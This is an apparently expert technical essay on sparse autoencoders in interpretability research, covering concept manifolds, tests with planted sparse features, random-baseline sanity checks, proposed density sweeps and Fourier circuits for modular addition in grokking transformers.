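Researchers often call a circle or other smooth curved structure in activation space a manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an autoencoder can represent one. Goodfire, the interpretability company where many of them work, also published a less technical account, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, which uses temperature as one example.

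In compact capture, the same small group of latents represents every temperature, and only their strengths change. These latents would be dense within text about temperature. In shattering, which is a lookup code, each narrow range of temperatures has its own latent. Dilution lies between the two. Several latents are active at each temperature, neighbouring temperatures share some of them, and the whole group is larger than it needs to be.

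A circle shows why a sparsity penalty favours smaller pieces. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point. Two of them are active at almost every point, so each latent has a density of 50% within the context. With more latents spaced evenly around the circle, each point needs only its two nearest neighbours. If the reconstruction is exact and the circle has radius 1, the L1 penalty falls as follows:

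| Latents | Density of each latent within the context | Average L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 25% | 1.05 |
| 24 | 8% | 1.01 |

The density keeps falling as the dictionary grows, even though the circle stays the same. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on such a circle and found that they divided it into smaller and smaller pieces.

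Michaud and colleagues worried that an autoencoder could use many of its latents on a common manifold, leaving fewer for rarer features. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features because most of its latents went to a single manifold. This is a problem for nostalgebraist's hope that a limited dictionary would prevent lookup codes, because the limit helps only if learning a new feature lowers the autoencoder's loss more than dividing an old one further.

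But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders soon stopped benefiting from extra latents and didn't divide the structure in this way. Engels and colleagues found an intensity direction in their circles, which suggests that real features might vary like this. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether the problem occurs in practice.

Bhalla and colleagues tested all three patterns on artificial data containing 48 known structures, including circles, spheres and helices. TopK autoencoders captured the structures most compactly when about four latents were active. The structures shattered with fewer active latents and became diluted with many more.

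They then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with an L0 of 64, 128 or 256. For each concept, they added the most useful latents to a group one at a time and measured how much of the structure the group explained. The explained share kept growing well after the group had more latents than the structure had dimensions, as they expected from dilution.

In Goodfire's temperature example, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" was active at one end of the range, and another, for extreme heat, was active at the other. Neither represents temperature as a whole. If the model has one variable for temperature that is active whenever the topic comes up, these latents make that variable look sparser than it is, even within text about weather.

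Many of the latents for years responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in ten, while others carried information about the decade. With one latent for each last digit and one for each decade, twenty latents could cover a century with two active at a time, whereas one latent per year would take a hundred. So an autoencoder doesn't always turn a combination of variables into a lookup code.

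The temperature example doesn't settle whether the model treats temperature as continuous. Bhalla and colleagues found that moving between points on such structures changed the model's output smoothly. But when Gupta and colleagues steered days, they saw smooth changes if they steered near the output and steps if they steered in early layers. Running the same early-layer test on temperature would show whether the model treats it as continuous.

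### How selective has the search been?

Most of these examples come from topics where researchers had reason to expect a pattern. Days and months repeat, and earlier work on small networks had already found circles in modular addition. Mendel called this a streetlight effect, after the person who looks for lost keys only where there is light. He took it as a sign that much more structure remains to be found. He may be right, but we can learn little from successes on hand-picked topics about how many topics would fail.

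The broadest search produced few clear examples. Engels and colleagues divided GPT-2's latents into 1,000 groups and looked at plots for 500 of them. On their automatic score for irreducibility, days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th, so most groups with similar scores had no structure the team could recognise. They also looked at plots for about 2,000 groups from Mistral, where only days and months stood out.

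This could mean that such features are rare, but the method could also have missed many. A circle in a flat plot is much easier to recognise than a structure in five dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues found that cosine similarity, which the search used to form its groups, failed to group the leading latents for colours, days and temperature. Measures based on which latents are active together did better.

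A search using one of these measures recovered temperature, colour and political bias without anyone specifying them in advance. It also found an unexpected structure that represented uncertainty about scientific measurements. This is better evidence than another hand-picked topic would be, but we can't infer from a few successful examples what share of a model's features have this form.

The claim that manifolds are "ubiquitous" rests partly on prompts that vary one quantity, such as temperature, and keep the rest of the sentence nearly the same, so a plot of the main directions of variation will tend to show that quantity even if it plays only a small role in ordinary text.

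The number code is the best evidence so far for variables that are dense within a context, because its parts combine freely and changing it changes the model's answers. But it has only a few circles, whereas nostalgebraist's argument requires many such groups of variables sharing the same dimensions. The experiments on numbers used prompts that contained sums, so they can't show what happens in those dimensions when a prompt contains no sum.

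The plane that contains the day circle may be shared with other features. Gupta and colleagues found that in ordinary web text, a given day's position in this plane varied by 0.65 times the circle's radius. Most of this variation came from the preceding words, which moved all seven days together. Subtracting that common shift reduced the variation to 0.23. The plane therefore carries information besides the day, which might be interference from unrelated features or context that the model uses. To tell which, we would need to know what the plane contains when the text doesn't mention a day, and whether later layers use it.

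## What do experiments with planted sparse features show?

Sparse autoencoders recovered almost every planted feature in some experiments but missed nearly all of them in others, even though those features were sparse and the data met the method's assumptions.

### Planting features and scoring their recovery

The experimenter works in six steps:

1. Draw m random directions of length 1 in a space of d dimensions. These are the planted features.
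2. For each artificial activation vector, decide at random which features are active, according to their densities.
3. Draw a strength for each active feature.
4. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength and add up the results.
5. Train a sparse autoencoder on these sums alone.
6. Compare the columns of its decoder with the planted directions.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For each planted direction fᵢ, the experimenter finds the most similar decoder column dⱼ, and then averages these best matches over all the features:

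MMCS = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

The mean maximum cosine similarity takes each planted feature's cosine similarity with its closest latent and averages over the features. A perfect dictionary scores 1, but a useless one can still score well above 0. If two planted features are at right angles and the autoencoder's only latent lies halfway between them, its cosine similarity with each is 0.71, so the average is also 0.71 even though the autoencoder has recovered neither feature. Large dictionaries also contain fairly close matches by chance. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with any given feature.

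Some researchers therefore count the features whose best match exceeds a cosine similarity threshold such as 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. Several features can also have the same latent as their best match. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this by pairing each latent with a different feature and choosing the pairs that give the highest average similarity.

For a language model, researchers can't compute any of these scores. They can compute the explained variance:

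explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activation vectors)

This is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always predicting the average vector. A high value doesn't mean the autoencoder has recovered the planted features, because any combination of latents that adds up to roughly the right vector will score well. The autoencoders that learned pairs of colours and shapes are a small example of this.

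The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow. If none of the 3,200 random directions in the earlier 100-dimensional example were a planted feature, the best match for a given activation vector would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.35, and subtracting its contribution would remove 12% of the vector's squared length. Twenty equally successful steps would leave only 8%. Later steps would probably remove somewhat less, and an autoencoder has to choose all its latents at once. But a dictionary with no true features could clearly still explain much of the variance.

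### The 2022 interim study

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge introduced this test to interpretability research in a 2022 interim study at the AI company Conjecture. They planted 512 features as directions in a 256-dimensional space. About five were active in each vector, so on average each feature was active in about 1% of vectors. Some features were more common than others, and active features had strengths between 0 and 1.

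The autoencoder found nearly all of the planted directions when the L1 penalty was between about 0.03 and 0.3. This slightly surprised the team, who had thought it might reconstruct the data well without finding them. Weaker penalties gave a low reconstruction error but recovered the directions poorly. Dictionary size mattered less, since recovery fell only slowly as the dictionary grew from one to eight times the number of features.

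The team had used their knowledge of the planted features to find the right penalty. A language model's true features are unknown, so they looked for signs that don't depend on knowing them. The most interesting is agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. A dictionary can be wrong in many ways, so two autoencoders that learn the same directions have probably both found the true ones. To measure agreement, the team matched each direction in the smaller dictionary to the most similar one in the larger dictionary, then averaged the similarities. In the planted data, agreement was high where the autoencoders recovered the features well.

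They then tried this on the MLP activations of a small six-layer language model, where agreement never rose above about 0.4. In the planted data, some latents stopped activating once the dictionary was larger than the number of features. This didn't happen in the language model even with 102,400 latents, which could mean that the model has more than 100,000 features. They warned readers not to rely on that number, and suspected that they hadn't trained the autoencoders on enough data.

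The low agreement is therefore weak evidence about the model's features. High agreement wouldn't have been conclusive either, because two autoencoders with the same tendency towards absorption or lookup codes could learn the same wrong directions. As a more direct check, a commenter proposed training autoencoders on data that clearly don't contain many features, such as random points in a square, to see whether they learn many anyway.

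### Sixteen times as many features per dimension

The 2022 data had two features per dimension. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 32, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active. In one version of the data, every feature had a density of 0.625%. In the other, densities ranged from about 0.0003% to 6.3%, so every feature was still sparse. The features were independent in both versions. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which matched the true number of features and the average number active.

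The team trained four kinds of autoencoder: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. A Matryoshka autoencoder has a nested dictionary. The first few latents must reconstruct the input on their own, and so must each larger group that includes them. This encourages the autoencoder to put common, general features in the smallest group.

| Autoencoder | Features recovered, equal densities | Features recovered, unequal densities |
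|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 out of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

Explained variance did not show which dictionary was right. With equal densities, the three autoencoders that recovered almost nothing still explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal densities, all four explained about 71%, although TopK recovered roughly five times as many features as the others.

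The team attributes TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input, which allows fewer alternative solutions. That may be part of the explanation, but BatchTopK has the same limit on average and only lets the number vary between inputs, as the number of planted features did. I'm surprised that such a small difference would reduce recovery from 99.9% to 0.1%, and I would want to see results from other training settings before blaming the design.

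When the planted features had unequal densities, the autoencoders recovered almost only the most common ones. The share of features recovered makes this look worse than it is, because the most common 43% of the planted features account for about 99% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 8% account for about 55%. The rarest features appear in only one vector out of 300,000, so an autoencoder loses little by missing them.

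Because autoencoders tend to learn common features over rare ones, a bias towards rare features is unlikely to be the reason if an autoencoder misses a dense variable. Absorption, combined latents or a low L0 would be more plausible explanations.

### Was the planted problem solvable?

A test on planted data is fair only if the activation vectors contain enough information to identify the features. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) applies the compressed-sensing formula for the number of dimensions needed, k log(m/k), where k is the number of active features and m is the total. For 20 active features out of 3,200, this is 20 × ln(160), or about 101, and the data had 100 dimensions. The formula leaves out a constant, so we can't tell whether 100 dimensions are enough, but they are uncomfortably close to the boundary.

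The table compares this problem with the 2022 data and with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, SynthSAEBench. The last column gives the typical interference, √(k/d), for features of strength 1.

| Data | Features (m) | Dimensions (d) | Average active (k) | k ln(m/k) | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 interim study | 512 | 256 | 5 | 23 | 0.14 |
| *Sanity Checks* | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 101 | 0.45 |
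| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 210 | 0.21 |

An interference of 0.45 is a serious problem for an encoder that works in one linear step. If we gave it the true directions and let it pick the twenty features with the highest readings, only about seven of them would be active on average. An active feature would read about 1, give or take 0.45, but nearly 3,200 inactive features would have errors of the same size, and some of them would read above 1 by chance.

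O'Neill and colleagues prove that an encoder made of one linear step and a simple nonlinearity can't recover every sparse combination of features, even where compressed sensing guarantees that recovery is possible. The encoder's readings overlap because they all depend on the same d numbers, and applying a threshold to each reading separately isn't enough to undo the overlap.

One study compared autoencoders with sparse coding, which searches for the coefficients of each vector separately. In the main test, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three active at a time, sparse coding was more than 10% better at inferring the features' strengths and about 10% better at learning their directions. Its advantage was larger where the formula predicts that recovery is possible.

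TopK learned 99.9% of the directions in *Sanity Checks* when the densities were equal, so the directions could be learned in at least that case. The other three autoencoders therefore didn't fail because information was missing. Working out which features are active in one vector is much harder than learning the directions from many vectors, where the errors can average out. This difficulty, caused by the overlap, may well explain why the wrong dictionaries did so well on explained variance. If an encoder with the right directions still picks mostly wrong features, the right directions improve explained variance only slightly, and training only weakly favors them.

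The answer is less clear when features have unequal densities, since no autoencoder recovered even half of the features. The test also has more interference than we would usually expect in a language model. Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, would need about 460 features active at once to have as much.

### Random baselines on a real language model

The second half of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* asks whether the usual measures can detect a bad dictionary in a language model. The team trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, alongside three baselines that keep part of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values:

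- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can move each direction, but the cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at or above 0.8.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so what each latent responds to is fixed in advance apart from a threshold.

They compared these on explained variance and on two tasks, probing and editing. For probing, they picked the latent that best separated texts with a certain property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and trained a classifier on that latent. Guessing would score 0.50. For editing, they replaced the latents for one word with those for another. For example, swapping latents from "Tokyo" into "Paris" should change the country the model names but not the language it names. The table gives the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160.

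| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The baselines match fully trained autoencoders, as the team concludes, only if we choose a different baseline for each measure. The soft-frozen decoder does as well at editing but worse at probing, while the frozen decoder comes close at probing but does much worse at editing. Across two models, three layers and several versions of the baselines, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons is weak evidence that there is none.

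The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can turn 37 degrees towards it, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The team correctly calculates that a random direction has practically no chance of starting close enough to reach a given feature exactly, but partial alignment could be enough for good scores.

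A stricter version of the baseline partly addresses this objection. It requires each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its start, so the direction can reach a similarity of at most 0.31 with a feature at right angles to that start. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the probing and editing scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68.

The patterns a latent responds to also depend on the encoder, which both decoder baselines leave free to learn. The soft-frozen autoencoder's interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training, may therefore reflect real learning. The frozen-encoder baseline is more informative because random weights determine what its latents respond to. Roughly 30% of those latents still scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

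I think these results support a narrower conclusion than the headline. Full training usually improves an autoencoder, but good scores on these measures don't establish that its directions are right. The team describes its findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method. TopK's success with planted features didn't carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were also competitive.

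### A benchmark with correlated features and hierarchies

Independent features are convenient but unrealistic. SynthSAEBench plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and adds three complications:

- Frequencies are uneven, with a few common features and a long tail of rare ones.
- About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees of parents and children, and at most one child of each parent can be active at a time.
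- Weak correlations link features outside these trees as well as within them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect a language model to have more features than any autoencoder has latents. They also used the F1 score to measure how well each latent detected its closest feature. F1 combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present). A perfect score is 1.

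Matryoshka did best, with an F1 of about 0.88 and the directions closest to the planted ones, even though it reconstructed the data poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were close to each other and somewhat behind. Raising L0 improved recall but reduced precision, which researchers have also seen in language models.

Linear probes reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activation vectors contained the information in a form that a single linear readout could use. The autoencoders, which had no labels, didn't find the best readouts.

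Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstructed the data best but had poor latents. They choose latents one at a time, much as Deng and colleagues' sparse coding does. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, these autoencoders explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. The greater overlap between directions seems to have given them more ways to reconstruct the data by adding up the wrong directions.

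The team behind *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also ran its four autoencoders on this benchmark, with these results:

| Autoencoder | MMCS at L0 = 20 | MMCS at L0 = 100 | Explained variance at L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.84 |

Here Matryoshka came last, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it recovered directions best. The two teams used different recovery scores and training settings. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed how Matryoshka revives inactive latents and reported that this improved it. They left TopK out of their main comparison, so we can't check TopK's lead against their results. The reversal supports the suspicion that some failures in *Sanity Checks* come from how its autoencoders were trained.

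The benchmark is a lower-bound test because its features really are directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from the imperfect recovery that the autoencoders are the bottleneck, rather than the hypothesis that features are directions.

The benchmark supports that conclusion. If autoencoders fail even when the hypothesis is true, their failures on language models are poor evidence that it is false. But those failures are not evidence that it is true, and the same applies to sparsity. The benchmark reproduces several things researchers have seen in language models, such as good reconstruction with poor latents, but we don't know whether data with mostly dense features would reproduce them too.

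The benchmark contains a few dense features. If feature frequencies start at 40% and fall with the square root of rank, about fifteen features have a density above 10%. They account for two to three of the 34 features active on a typical input. The autoencoder for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B had about seven times as many dense latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average their scores over all latents, so we can't tell how well the autoencoders recovered the dense features. Reporting the scores by density would be an easy first step.

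### What would planted dense features add?

Nearly all the planted features in these experiments were sparse, so the results can show how often autoencoders detect sparse features, but not how often they report sparse features when the true ones are dense. To measure that, we need to run the same procedure on planted dense features.

An experiment on dense planted features has to change more than the density, because raising the density also increases the interference between features. Suppose we plant 3,232 features with a strength of 1 in 768 dimensions. At a density of 1%, about 32 are active at once, and the typical interference is 0.2. At 50%, more than 1,600 are active, and even after subtracting the constant part, the interference is about 1, as large as the signal. An autoencoder would fail at 50%, but the failure would show only that the space was too crowded.

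Holding the total variance fixed avoids this. For m independent on-off features with density p and strength 1, the total variance is m × p(1 − p). The table shows how many features give a total variance of 32.

| Density | Number of features | Average number active |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32,032 | 32 |
| 1% | 3,232 | 32 |
| 10% | 356 | 36 |
| 50% | 128 | 64 |

With random directions in 768 dimensions, the interference from varying features is √(32/768), or about 0.2, in every row. The experimenter would train autoencoders with the same dictionary sizes and L0 values on data from each row, because a researcher studying a language model doesn't know which row applies.

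An autoencoder could mislead us most on the last row. We could divide its 128 features into twelve groups of ten and one group of eight, and give every combination of active features within a group its own latent. A group of ten needs 1,023 latents, so the whole dictionary needs 12,531, which is fewer than many public autoencoders have. The reconstruction would be exact, with about thirteen latents active at a time instead of 64 and an average latent density of 0.1%. We couldn't use density alone to distinguish this dictionary from a correct one for the first row.

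This sweep could answer the open question of whether training would find such a solution. I suspect autoencoders would find parts of it, with latents for combinations of two or three features, because those combinations are common enough to learn early. The lookup code also works only for features that are either on or off, so the sweep should include dense variables whose strength varies continuously, and some that take both positive and negative values, as the opposed pairs of latents in Gemma suggest.

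The experimenter also needs to remove a second clue. In the last row, all the variance lies in 128 of the 768 dimensions, which anyone could detect with principal component analysis. The experimenter could also plant 768 dense features at right angles to each other, each with a strength of 0.41. This would make the variance equal in every direction while keeping the total at 32. It resembles the yes-or-no control that Deng and colleagues used for their sparsity measures.

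Mixtures of dense and sparse features are the most realistic case. For example, a mixture could have 64 features with a density of 50% and 16,016 with a density of 0.1%, and the two groups would each supply half of the variance. More than 99% of the features would be sparse, but on a typical input 32 of the 48 active features would be dense. By varying the dense share of the variance from zero to one, we could see how much dense activity is needed before an autoencoder shows any sign of it.

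### Existing studies of density

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran part of such a sweep, using 200 features in 20 dimensions, with the probability that a feature is absent ranging from 0 to 1. As the features became sparser, fewer of them activated the same latent. The researchers also proved, under certain assumptions about how the feature directions overlap, that an autoencoder recovers the features fully in the limit of extreme sparsity, where at most one is active at a time.

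One of their examples shows what goes wrong otherwise. Three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, but the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension, so only their difference of 0.2 remains. The autoencoder estimates the strengths as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the strongest feature look weaker than the first and misses the third.

This is strong evidence that density is harmful when features share dimensions, but the experiment doesn't separate density from crowding. With 200 features in 20 dimensions, a density of 10% means that 20 are active at once, and the interference is as large as the signal. The directions also changed, because Cui and colleagues obtained them by training toy networks like those Elhage and colleagues studied. These networks drop most dense features, and an autoencoder can't recover features that the network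 hasn't stored.

*Sparse but Wrong* shows that the claim about extreme sparsity doesn't extend to features at right angles, since its autoencoder recovered dense ones when L0 was correct. In the main test by O'Neill and colleagues, the features had a density of 19%, and autoencoders did worse than sparse coding. But when the team tripled the number of active features, they also increased the crowding. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the feature frequencies in their benchmark, but they only lowered them, which made the features sparser.

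### Comparing planted data with a language model

The useful results of a sweep would be those that we can measure both in planted data and in a language model:

- the share of latents active on more than 10% of inputs
- the share of these latents that have an opposite
- whether an autoencoder still learns dense latents after the experimenter removes the directions of the first set
- how fast the reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows, and how much of it a linear map can predict
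- how well autoencoders with different random starting points agree, both on individual latents and on the space that the dense ones span.

Interpretability scores don't belong on this list, because planted features have no meaning for anyone to recognise.

If purely sparse data never produced dense latents in opposed pairs, but mixtures with a moderate dense share did, that would be good evidence that Gemma's dense latents come from dense variables. If instead the 50% row produced much the same results as the 0.1% row, we could learn very little about the density of a model's features from a dictionary of sparse latents. A match with one kind of planted data wouldn't be proof, since correlations, hierarchies or curved structures could produce similar numbers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a similar comparison, using synthetic data built on different hypotheses about how models represent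 things.

Their software lets users change the firing probabilities. At the standard size, training one autoencoder takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100, a GPU common in AI research. Testing four densities with three values of L0 and five random starting points would take 60 runs, or less than a day of computing, although the row with 32,032 features would take somewhat longer.

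## What does a Fourier transformer contain, and what would a sparse autoencoder make of it?

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means the answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 50 + 80 gives 17. The network receives the two numbers and an equals sign, and outputs a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers.

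The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised these but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

### How the network adds

Adding hours on a clock face is addition modulo 12. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because the two angles add up and pass the top of the dial. The network does something similar with five dials at once. On a dial with frequency k, each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn. The network relies on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

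On the dial with k = 14, the number 50 lies at 70 degrees and 80 lies at 328 degrees. The two angles add up to 398 degrees, which is the same position as 38 degrees, where 17 lies.

The network can't add angles directly because it stores each position as two coordinates. It works in three steps, where wₖ stands for 2πk/113:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa) for each of the five frequencies, and does the same for b.
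2. The attention and MLP layers combine these using two identities from school trigonometry:
 cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)
 sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights combine the results into cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) and add these up over the five frequencies.

When c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so all five cosines equal 1 and the logit peaks. For a wrong answer, some of the cosines are small or negative.

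One frequency would be enough in principle. Because 113 is prime, the 113 numbers all have different positions on every dial, so each cosine reaches 1 only at the right answer. But the margin would be tiny. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998, because eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the next-highest answers, which are off by 16, score 2.59.

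### How did ablations confirm this?

Nanda and colleagues found the sines and cosines in the weights before testing them. The matrix that turns MLP activations into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the network's loss by only 3% and left its accuracy unchanged.

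The team then ablated (removed) parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise or a leftover from memorisation.

A similar test on the MLP activations gave the same result. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss. Removing only those directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability. This is unusually strong evidence that the directions are enough to produce the answer and that the network needs them.

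A recurrent network, which processes its input one token at a time, learned the same method when trained on the same task. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) found six frequencies in the network. Removing any one of them left accuracy above 99%, removing three reduced it to 87%, and removing all six reduced it to chance. This is consistent with the transformer result because the loss also measures confidence, and a network can lose much of its margin and still rank the right answer first.

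### The pizza variant

Similar networks sometimes use the same circles differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above the "clock" and describes an alternative, the "pizza". It compares a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally, using addition modulo 59.

The clock multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which attention makes possible. Without this multiplication, the network averages the two positions, which gives a point inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 5 add up to 6, as do 2 and 4, and the midpoint of each pair lies in the direction of 3. The pair 7 and 11 also adds up to 6 (modulo 12), but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to identify which line the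 midpoint is on.

To do this, it must treat opposite directions alike, which it can do by using absolute values. If t is the midpoint's angle, then |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and 2t is the angle of the sum. An MLP can compute absolute values easily, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two sums differ. More generally, the pizza's logit for one frequency is the clock's logit multiplied by |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero when the two numbers are nearly opposite. Several circles help because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

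This factor distinguishes the pizza from the clock. In the network with constant attention, the right answer's logit depended strongly on the difference between a and b. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%. This network answered 33% of pairs correctly with a single circle and 91% with its three main circles. The standard transformer needed only three circles to reach 100%.

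The team also varied the strength of attention between these two extremes. Networks with strong attention tended to learn clocks, while those with weak attention tended to learn pizzas. The boundary was fairly sharp and moved as the network got wider. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular embeddings, and some of the others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves. We can't assume a network has learned a Fourier method just because it can add.

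### Two meanings of "sparse"

Researchers often describe these networks as sparse, meaning that they use few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' transformer uses five of the 56 frequencies possible modulo 113. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that, for addition modulo 97, five frequencies (one of them a constant) accounted for 98.5% of the energy (the sum of squared values) in a transformer's embedding. In networks without attention, the figure was about 75%.

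The task does not require a network to use only a few frequencies. According to the literature review in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier one-layer transformers used three to eight frequencies, but one-layer networks without attention used every available one. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, cite a proof that some wide networks with one hidden layer must use all the frequencies to separate right answers from wrong ones by the largest possible margin.

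The variables, however, are dense. A cosine is zero only at exactly a quarter or three quarters of a turn, and none of the 113 numbers lies there on any of the dials, so each cosine is non-zero for all 113 numbers. Each sine is zero only for the number 0. Even if we count values smaller than a tenth of the maximum as zero, each coordinate is active for about 93% of numbers.

The network uses few frequencies, but its variables are about as dense as possible. So the fact that a model uses few frequencies isn't evidence that its features are sparse.

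### What would an autoencoder learn from one number?

We can work out which dictionary the sparsity penalty favours. Suppose the embedding of a number is the sum of one point from each of five circles, which all have radius A and lie in planes at right angles to each other. The embedding then has ten coordinates, a cosine and a sine for each circle.

Each signed coordinate takes two latents, as with the opposed pairs in Gemma, so the Fourier description needs 20 latents. Every number activates ten of them, except 0, which activates five, so each latent is active on about half of the numbers. The absolute value of a sine or cosine averages 2/π, or about 0.637, so the L1 penalty averages 10 × 0.637A, or 6.37A (leaving out the factor λ).

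A lookup code needs 113 latents, one for each number, with one active at a time. By Pythagoras, each embedding vector has length √5 × A, so the penalty is 2.24A, about a third as much. No dictionary can reconstruct the vectors exactly with a smaller penalty, because the activations are the lengths of steps along the decoder directions, and steps that add up to less than a vector's length can't reach its end.

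The table also includes two codes that divide each circle separately.

| Description | Latents | Active at once | Average L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier coordinates | 20 | about 10 | 6.37A |
| 24 directions around each circle | 120 | up to 10 | 5.03A |
| One latent per number on each circle | 565 | 5 | 5A |
| One latent per number | 113 | 1 | 2.24A |

Dividing the circles more finely does little to reduce the number of active latents, because five circles still need at least five. Most of the reduction comes from combining the circles, which works because a number's position on one circle determines its position on the other four.

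An ordinary encoder can compute the lookup code. The latent for 50 projects the input number's embedding onto the direction of 50's embedding. This projection is proportional to the sum of five cosines that gives the network's logits, with the input's distance from 50 in place of a + b − c. The projection is 2.24A for 50 and at most 1.16A for any other number, so subtracting a threshold between these values and applying ReLU gives a latent that is active only for 50. This is again possible because 113 is prime. If the modulus were 112 and every frequency a multiple of 14, numbers eight apart would have identical embeddings and no encoder could separate them.

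A large enough dictionary therefore has its lowest loss with the lookup code. An autoencoder with only one latent for each of the network's 128 embedding dimensions already has room for all 113 numbers. With 20 latents, the Fourier description fits but the lookup code doesn't. For sizes in between, the best solution is probably some compromise, and it's hard to work out on paper which compromise training would find.

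With TopK, the result depends on k. If k is 1, only the lookup code reconstructs the embeddings exactly. If k is 5, the Fourier description can keep only the larger coordinate on each circle, which captures 82% of the squared length on average. If k is 10, both descriptions are exact, so the TopK loss does not distinguish between them.

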